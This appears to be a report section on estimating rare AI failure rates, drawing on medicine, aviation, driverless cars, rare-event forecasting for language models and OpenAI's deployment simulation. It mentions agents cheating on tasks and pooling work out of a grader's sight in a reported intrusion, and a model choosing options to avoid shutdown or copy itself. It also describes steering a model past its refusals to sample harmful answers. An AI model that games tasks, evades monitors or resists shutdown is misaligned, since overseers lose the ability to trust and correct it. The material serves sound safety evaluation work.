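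The rule became known through medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). At the time, many surgeons who had taken up keyhole operations were claiming that none of their patients had died. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

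The limits look worse beside the number of times people use a popular AI system. The table assumes a billion queries a day.

| Clean tests | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate | Time users take to send as many queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million | 0.03 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 | under 1 second |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 | about 4 minutes |
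| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 | 3 days |

The third column gives upper bounds, not forecasts. A system that passes all 10,000 tests may never fail, but the tests can't distinguish it from one that fails 300,000 times a day.

The same calculation in reverse shows how easily a test misses a rare failure. A failure that happens once in 100,000 interactions has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99999^10,000) of appearing at least once in 10,000 tests. About nine in ten evaluators would therefore report no failures, even if they all ran the test properly.

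The rule also assumes that the grader recognises every failure and that the tests are a random sample of real use. AILuminate's 12,000 prompts, for example, could at best put an upper bound of 0.025% on the rate of severe failures for similar prompts. They give no bound for kinds of request that the benchmark leaves out.

### When tests repeat one another

Evaluators often put the same prompt to a model several times, because its answers vary. Suppose they use 1,000 prompts and sample ten answers to each. They have 10,000 results, but a prompt that provokes a failure once is likely to do so again, so ten answers to one prompt are less informative than single answers to ten prompts. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how alike the answers are. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if all ten always agree. With m answers per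 prompt, the *effective sample size* is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 10,000 results are equivalent to about 1,800 independent ones. The limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 0.17%, or 1.7 million failures a day in the example above. If ρ is 1, the nine extra answers per prompt add no information.

Evaluators can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because all its results are the same. They have to assume a value or use one from a test that had failures. The formula is also only approximate for very rare failures, since statisticians derived it for the uncertainty of an average.

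Some recent evaluations allow for this kind of dependence. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks that AI agents pose while they work, derives its cases from 76 source tasks. It calculates a 95% interval for the failure rate using a bootstrap that keeps related cases together. Each of 5,000 repetitions draws 76 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and includes every case derived from each one. The interval reflects how much the failure rate varies across these samples. This method doesn't help when a test has no failures, because every redrawn sample also has none and the interval runs from zero to zero.

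The textbook method has the same flaw. It takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relying on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. With no failures, the standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared methods by simulation, drawing true performance levels and checking how often each method's interval contained them. Bayesian intervals and an older formula, the Wilson interval, remained reliable in small samples, but the CLT intervals did not. For a test with no failures in n trials, the 95% Wilson interval has an upper limit of about 3.8/n. This is a little above the rule of three, mainly because the Wilson interval leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one.

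The paper's warning is about evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. That is sensible advice for a test of accuracy, where right and wrong answers are both common. For rare failures, whether a sample is large enough depends on how many failures the evaluator expects to see, so even 10,000 tests may be a small sample.

### Aircraft software

Aviation engineers ran into this problem decades ago. Civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

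The requirement is hard to check. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system runs for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

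When developers fix each fault as it turns up, they find the frequent faults first, and the faults that remain are rarer and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli used the trend in one program's failures to predict how its reliability would improve with further repairs. Its failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Developers who train a model on the failures they have found should probably expect the remaining failures to be rarer and slower to find too.

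Backups can make a system's calculated failure rate very low, but the calculation assumes that they fail independently. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails only when two of them fail together, the calculated rate is about three in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another. A developer who multiplies the failure rate of a model's refusals by that of a separate filter makes the same assumption. Testing can't easily verify it either, because two programs could fail together hundreds of times more often than the multiplication suggests and a century of tests would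 probably still show no joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini also turned the clean record into a forecast. If an observer starts with no view about the failure rate, the chance that a system with a failure-free record of length t₀ will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50:50 chance of running another 1,000 without failing. An engineer who wants the same chance for a billion hours would first have to run the program for a billion hours without a failure.

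They applied similar reasoning to a developer's reputation. If a development process has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases, the probability that the next one is safe would be 11/12, with about an 8% chance that it is unsafe. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but successive frontier models are meant to differ.

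In reply to these arguments, Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showed that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he thought it unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that readers had taken a fixed numerical limit from their earlier paper, when they had meant that the limit depends on how much testing someone can do. Faster computers had since made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt was now whether people could trust the test equipment, including the part that decides what counts as a failure.

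AI evaluation is in much the same position. Evaluators can run many copies of a chatbot at once, so they don't have to wait as they would with an aircraft. A large developer can run 3 million short queries, but the same number of day-long agent tasks would be much harder to run. Cheaper testing also goes with heavier use, so the failure rate that a developer needs to rule out keeps falling as the tests get bigger.

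### Test miles for driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016) brought the argument to a wider public in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars are at least that safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

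That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and it would take longer if they were safer.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on an engineers' mailing list, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are common enough that a test of about a million miles would work, such as 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from becoming fatal, so a low crash rate should mean a low death rate.

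This is a good answer if driverless cars crash in the same ways as people do. Kalra and Paddock note that driverless cars may also introduce new dangers, such as cyberattacks. An attack on a whole fleet could kill many people even if the number of crashes had barely changed beforehand. For AI systems, we know much less about the ratio of minor to severe failures than we do about the ratio of crashes to deaths, so we need evidence to tell whether common failures can forecast rare ones.

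### What prior evidence adds

Evaluators usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods express that knowledge as a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. When a test finds no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of prior. Littlewood and Strigini's formula uses a prior meant to express ignorance. After 10,000 interactions without a failure, it gives a 9% chance that the next 100,000 will also have none. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, gives about 30%.

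*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends that analysts put their own beliefs into the prior, partly because of such disagreements. It also warns that cautious upper limits can lead to worse decisions later. If one system had no failures in 100 tests and another had 20 in 1,000, someone who compared the first system's upper limit (3%) with the second's observed rate (2%) would choose the second, even though only that system had failed. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly criticizes the rule of three, and adds that multiplying several upper limits together gives a result far more pessimistic than 95% confidence requires.

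The objection to candid priors is that few people can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires them to specify less. In the version in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the evaluator states only how confident she is that a system meets some ambitious target. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that leaves her least confident after the test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as she specifies her beliefs more fully.

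Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND example. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that driverless cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, she puts the remaining 10% on a death rate just above the human one, where miles without a death are the weakest evidence against it. Her odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the evidence has to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1. After n miles without a death, the factor is roughly e^(n(p − ε)), where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the target rate. She therefore needs 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If she starts out only 10% sure, the factor has to be 171, and she needs 476 million miles.

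The same arithmetic applies to an AI system. Suppose a developer aimed for a failure rate of one in 100 million and wants to show that the actual rate is below one in a million. Under the rule of three, it needs 3 million tests without a failure. A developer who was already 90% sure of meeting the target would need about 750,000. One who was only 10% sure would need about 5.2 million, and one who was 95% sure would need none.

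So the method's conclusion is only as reliable as the prior evidence behind it. Zhao and colleagues suggest two sources of such evidence: the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify separately. Frontier AI has little of the first, for the reasons given in section 1. The second may be available in some cases, for example where ordinary software blocks an agent from deleting a database. But it is hard to see what evidence would justify 90% confidence that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice less than once in 100 million conversations.

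Updates weaken the evidence further. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million clean miles when the company replaces its software. If the evaluator is certain that the new version is at least as safe, she needs no more miles. If she is 99% sure, she needs 19 million more. If she is 80% sure, she needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch, because she no longer has any direct reason to think that the new version meets the target. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a limit to how much an old record can contribute. In its example, 1,000 clean scenarios from an earlier setting raise confidence in a new one from 84.4% to 89.9%, and more old evidence beyond that adds little. AI developers update models often, so this matters to them at least as much as to carmakers.

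More passed tests can even reduce confidence in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that this can happen when prior evidence is weak and the tests may depend on one another. A reliable system would produce a very long run without failures, but so would a mediocre one if each test nearly repeated the last. A cautious evaluator may come to favour the second explanation.

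### Releasing in stages

A developer can also release a system to a few users first and expand only if nothing goes wrong. After n interactions without a failure, a failure rate as high as 3/n still can't be ruled out. At that rate, a second stage of the same size would produce three failures on average, and a stage ten times larger would produce 30. The average is 30 whether the release grows from 10,000 interactions to 100,000 or from 100 million to a billion.

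Releasing a system in stages is a large improvement on releasing it all at once. A jump from 10,000 clean tests to a billion queries could bring 300,000 failures. Five tenfold stages would reach the same scale with at most about 30 failures expected in each, and a developer who paused at the first failure would see far fewer. But the developer has to notice that failure, and OpenAI went weeks without acting on the warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion. Undetected failures make a stage look clean, which seems to justify a bigger one. Early users may also differ from later ones, which would make their clean record a poor guide to how the system will perform later.

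*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how quickly a fleet of driverless cars could grow under such a policy. The company first chooses an acceptable chance of an accident. Its record of driving without accidents determines a "confidence horizon", the amount of further driving before the risk exceeds that limit. Each period without accidents extends the horizon, but a growing fleet covers that amount of driving in less time.

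Without prior evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 90% chance of no failure over only one-ninth as many interactions as have already passed without one. After 10,000 interactions without a failure, that is about 1,100 more. Tenfold stages go far beyond this, so they make sense only if the developer can tolerate some failures or has good reasons, apart from the tests, to expect none.

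Aviation arguably works this way already. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights, while there might be only 1,000 test flights before certification. Those tests can't support confidence in the type's lifetime, but they may support confidence in the first six months with a few aircraft, and those months then support confidence in the next six with a larger fleet. The argument also relies on evidence that the software may contain no faults, and nobody can yet offer such evidence for a large language model. Aircraft fleets also grow slowly, whereas a popular AI system can reach millions of users almost at once unless its developer limits access.

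Staging limits how many failures occur, but it doesn't make any one of them less severe. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, the developer would need good evidence that it wouldn't happen before the first stage.

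## Can small tests forecast failures at deployment scale?

The rule of three uses only whether each test failed. Evaluators can learn more by measuring how close each query came to a failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Two queries that each got a refusal can therefore carry very different risks.

The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that a single sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to forecast failures in simulated deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test.

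### Queries that look safe

Many requests have a small probability of eliciting a harmful response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without *jailbreaks* (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards). Each model received each request once with random sampling turned off, then 10,000 times with it on.

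| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The grader, a small language model, may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that produced only harmless answers would still have at least one flagged. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader's error rate was lower than that. Unless it wrongly flagged the other models' answers more often, false alarms can't explain much more than 18% of requests for any of them.

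### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues define three measures for a deployment of n queries.

*Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. It indicates how well the most effective query works.

*Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%, so it counts only queries that routinely produce the behaviour.

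*Aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one failure occurs when each query gets one answer. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it equals

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The measures can disagree sharply, as two invented deployments of 10,000 queries show.

| Deployment | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency (above 50%) | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query at 60%, the rest at zero | 60% | 1 in 10,000 | 60% |
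| Every query at 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 | 63% |

A developer can block the dangerous queries in the first deployment, but has no specific queries to block in the second. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues also found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

### Extending the line

All three measures depend mainly on the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test usually omits the worst of these. Jones and colleagues estimate the probabilities of the missing queries from the highest probabilities in the test.

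The forecasting method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and can take any value, so a straight line through the scores can be extended indefinitely without implying a probability above 100%.

Next, they take the ten highest scores in the test and note what share of the queries scored at least that high. In a test of 1,000 queries, that share is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth. They then fit a straight line by least squares:

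log(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores. Let Q be the score that only one query in n exceeds. The share is then 1/n, which gives

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints the last line with log n − b, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Converting Q back into a probability gives e^(−e^(−Q)), the forecast of worst-query risk for n queries.

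In an invented example, the top 1-in-100 query in a test has an elicitation probability of 0.06%, and the top 1-in-1,000 query has a probability of 0.7%. The line goes through these two points instead of ten to keep the arithmetic short.

| Query | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | −2.00 | 0.06% | Test |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | −1.60 | 0.7% | Test |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | −1.20 | 3.6% | Forecast |
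| Top 1 in 100,000 | −0.80 | 11% | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.40 to the score. In the formula, a is about −5.7 and b is about −16.1. With the sign as printed, the formula would give 99% for 100,000 queries and 97% for the 1-in-100 query, which the test had measured at 0.06%. The sign error is probably only in the printed equation, since forecasts that far off could hardly have matched the data as well as the paper reports.

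The same line gives behaviour frequency. A probability of 50% has a score of 0.37, and according to the line, about one query in 80 million scores at least that high. To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing n queries at random. They use measured probabilities for the ordinary queries and probabilities from the line for queries more extreme than any in the test.

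A small error in the test can cause a large error in the forecast. If the test had measured 0.35% instead of 0.7% for the 1-in-1,000 query, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 3.7%. With a measurement of 1.4%, it would be 24%. Using ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

The case for a straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a distribution from one of three families. For one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of values above a threshold falls in a nearly straight line as the threshold rises, once the threshold is high enough.

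Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores behave this way, based on an analogy with training language models. A model's errors fall along a predictable curve as developers use more computing power to train it. Looking for the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar curve. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but whether it works has to be tested on data.

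### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents or techniques. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer. The researchers removed any query that already contained the key word of the answer, then measured elicitation probabilities in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 others.

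They compared the method with a log-normal fit, which draws a bell curve through all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine the curve's shape. The table gives the mean error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (about 50) | 2.4 (about 250) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (about 6) | 3.7 (about 5,000) |
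| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 300) |

The extreme-value forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the mean error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 2,000 or more on average. In most of those cases, the forecast and the true probability were probably both very small, because the average error was below two percentage points. An error of this kind, such as forecasting one in a billion when the truth is one in a million, matters little over a thousand queries but a great deal over a billion.

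The method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. This advantage matters because underestimating risk before a release is usually more dangerous than overestimating it. The method's errors also shrank as the tests grew, from about 2 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to about 1.3 with 1,000. The log-normal fit hardly improved, since additional ordinary queries provide little information about extreme ones.

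The researchers also tried the method on a different kind of failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. It did so under 100,000 different sets of instructions about what kind of assistant to be. The method's mean error for worst-query risk was only 0.06 powers of ten, but the log-normal fit also did well, at 0.12. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools.

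All these models date from 2024, so the error rates may not hold for current ones. The paper's largest forecast also covered only about a thousandfold increase in queries, while developers need far larger ones, such as the millionfold increase from 1,000 test queries to a billion. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but in their experiment on automated attacks, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further.

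### The cost of measuring small probabilities

In the main experiments, the researchers avoided repeated sampling by choosing one sentence that contained the answer and calculating the probability that the model would write that exact sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out the many other ways the model could word the same dangerous information.

They therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. They used 10,000 queries, with 100 answers to each, or 500 where failures were scarce. The mean error for worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. Simply assuming that the deployment would be no worse than the test gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. In cases where the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test and rose above it in the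 deployment, the method forecast the rise 75% of the time. (That is its sensitivity, and leaves out false alarms.)

This is the more realistic test, but its failures were not very rare. A failure that happens once in 10,000 tries will almost always be missing from a sample of 500 answers. To see six failures at the 0.06% rate in the invented example, an evaluator would need perhaps 10,000 answers to a single query. Doing that for 1,000 queries would take 10 million answers, so a test with few queries can still be very large.

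### Sampling rare answers more cheaply

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with *importance sampling*, a standard way to estimate rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model that often gives harmful answers, sample from it, and then correct for the difference between it and the original model.

Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each time the answer appears, the evaluator counts it as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002 of a failure, because the unsafe version is 5,000 times more likely to produce it. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer appears about 250 times, for a total of 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. If the evaluator had drawn 500 samples from the original model instead, about 95% of such tests would have shown no failure. In practice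 there are many possible harmful answers, and the evaluator weights each one by the ratio of the probabilities that the two versions assign to that exact text.

The researchers make the unsafe version using *activation steering*. A model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. They compare the activations for harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then partly remove that direction from the activations while the model writes.

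Too much steering makes the estimates worse. A heavily steered model writes harmful answers that the original would almost never write, so these answers have tiny weights and add little information. The harmful answers that the original would write may hardly appear in the sample. Angell and colleagues keep the steered model close to the original by blending the two models' word probabilities, or by letting the steered model write only the start of an answer and the original finish it. An automatic search over a tenth of the requests picks the best combination.

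On StrongREJECT, 1,000 samples per request gave estimates that mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including when estimating rates of *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts.

The comparison covers only requests for which ordinary sampling found at least one harmful answer. When harmful answers are rarer than about one in 10,000, ordinary sampling is too unreliable to check the method's estimates. One of the paper's estimates for Phi-4 is five in a trillion, which is too rare to confirm by sampling. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so outside evaluators can use it on a commercial model only if the developer lets them.

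### A test on 7,725 queries

Small changes in wording could greatly change how likely a model was to give a harmful answer. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, keeping the meaning the same and not attempting a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the rewrite most likely to elicit one. An evaluator who measured only the original wording would have underestimated the risk from someone who phrased the request differently.

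The 309 requests and 25 rewrites gave 7,725 queries. Angell and colleagues put a random 30% into an evaluation set and treated the remaining 70% as a deployment. If F is the share of evaluation queries at or below some level of risk, the chance that n new queries include at least one above it is

1 − Fⁿ

If 1% of evaluation queries exceed a given risk level, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The forecasts matched results on the deployment set well at several risk levels.

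This test was easier than it may look, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set. The split was also random, so almost every request must have had rewrites in both sets, and the "unseen" queries were mostly new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set. The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the worst evaluation query, because F is 1 above that point, which makes the forecast zero. Forecasting for a much larger deployment would still require extrapolating, as Jones and colleagues do, and Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

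### Searching for rare inputs

Failures can also be rare because few inputs cause them. In an earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in three very small language models with the randomness switched off. They estimated how often random strings of text would make a model produce one particular *token* (a word or part of a word), choosing tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4 billion random inputs, but they allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

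One group of methods used importance sampling on the inputs, searching for strings that made the token more likely. The other group did not require finding such a string. Its best method split the model's activations into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was the more accurate approach, and both outperformed ordinary sampling.

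Recombining assumes that the two parts vary independently, which isn't quite true. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that recombining tends to give estimates that are too high, while the search methods often find no example and return zero. They propose a third method, which moves through the model's activations towards the rare event in small steps. It did best in two of the three models when over- and underestimates were penalised about equally, but recombining could do better when underestimates were penalised much more. A developer worried about catastrophes might therefore prefer recombining, even though it is more biased. Ranking the methods required knowing the true probabilities, which nobody knows for the rare failures of a large commercial model.

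Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) have since applied the idea of small steps to commercial systems. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce extremely long answers, using as few as 200 queries. Their method breaks a rare event into more common ones. If one answer in ten passes some length, one in ten of those passes a greater length, and one in ten of those passes the limit of interest, the overall probability is one in 1,000. At each step, the method keeps the prompts with the longest answers and varies them to find more prompts that produce long answers.

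This works because length comes in degrees, so the method can measure progress toward a failure. It would be harder to use for an agent that deletes the wrong database, since a session that ends well may give no sign of how close the agent came to deleting it. The prompts were also strings of tokens generated from random numbers. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are reference measures for comparing models and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

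*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses similarly concentrated sampling on arithmetic problems, where a small set of inputs causes a disproportionate share of the errors. Models that all scored above 99.9%, and would have looked almost identical by conventional test scores, differed by a factor of up to 2.4 in their estimated failure rates.

### When deployment differs from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of topics, wordings and users. Angell and colleagues make the same assumption when they forecast risk on unseen queries. Neither group tested this assumption, because each drew its "deployment" queries from the same computer-written pool as its test queries. Their experiments show what happens when only the number of queries changes.

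In real use, the queries themselves also change. Suppose 1% of a billion daily queries come from a new kind of use that the test left out, and one in 1,000 of those queries fails. Users would see 10,000 failures a day that the forecast didn't include. The rewriting experiment suggests that even a change in phrasing could matter. Attackers make the problem worse because they keep changing their queries until something works.

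A forecast can also fail when the test and deployment distributions match. If one query in 100,000 belongs to an unusually dangerous kind, a random test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of including any. Otherwise, the forecast would extrapolate from ordinary queries alone, even though the worst failures in a large deployment would come from the dangerous kind. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves.

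They propose building tests from past queries or a small trial release, and repeating the forecast while the system is in use. This would suit a staged release, because each stage would supply fresh queries and the next forecast would have to extrapolate only a little further. The forecasts would still leave out uses that begin only after the system is widely available.

### Failures nobody defined

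An elicitation probability refers to a particular behaviour, so before measuring one, an evaluator needs a rule that labels each answer as a failure or not, such as a key word, a fixed sentence or a grader's score. Without that rule, the evaluator has no probabilities to extrapolate from. Importance sampling also requires researchers to know which behaviour to steer the model towards. Evaluators can therefore use these methods to correct an underestimated failure rate, but not to discover a failure they haven't tested for.

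The Hugging Face intrusion shows the difference. Before July 2026, OpenAI could in principle have measured how often a single agent cheated on a task and forecast the rate for a larger set of tasks. That forecast would not have covered agents on separate tasks pooling their work, because a grader that reads only one agent's answers can't detect this. Angell and colleagues studied only single answers to single queries, though they describe how to extend their method to longer conversations.

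Evaluators could try a broader definition of failure. Wu and Hilton point out that a second model can turn a vague event into a measurable one, for example by judging whether code contains bugs. A grader that looked for any serious harm might flag a failure that nobody had listed, but only if it recognised the harm and the test included a situation in which that harm could happen. The ten highest scores would probably come from the most common kind of failure, such as careless medical advice. A line fitted to those scores would forecast how often careless advice occurs in a larger deployment, and a rarer, more severe failure could follow a completely different curve.

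## Can replaying real conversations predict failure rates?

A forecast based on test queries can be wrong if real users ask for different things. OpenAI tries to avoid this with *deployment simulation*, which replays real users' conversations with an older model and has an unreleased model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with how several OpenAI models behaved after release.

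### The five steps

1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model. They cut each one off after one of the user's messages and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix a grader's instructions for each. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
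5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Step 3 is aimed at untested failures, and step 4 at underestimated rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly covered dishonesty, such as a model claiming to have finished a task when it had not.

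GPT-5.4 was the strictest test because the researchers froze their forecasts for it before they looked at the outcomes. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team inspected the results. This second set was blind to the outcomes but not made entirely before release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

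### How good were the forecasts?

The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI uses in its system cards. The set covers nine of the 20 categories. Across three releases, 13 of the rates in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7.

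Only four of the 13 changes came with GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted all four correctly, and the difficult prompts predicted two. Extremist content also accounts for much of the overall gap between the two methods. The models' failure rate on the difficult prompts about extremism was 0% every time, so those prompts predicted no change at any of the three releases. Without that category, the simulation was right about 9 of 10 changes and the difficult prompts about 7, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, extremist content in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the failure rate on the difficult prompts about extremism stayed at 0%.

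The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

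The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times more common than others, and any forecast that separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate well with the outcomes. For GPT-5.4 alone, the paper's published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2.

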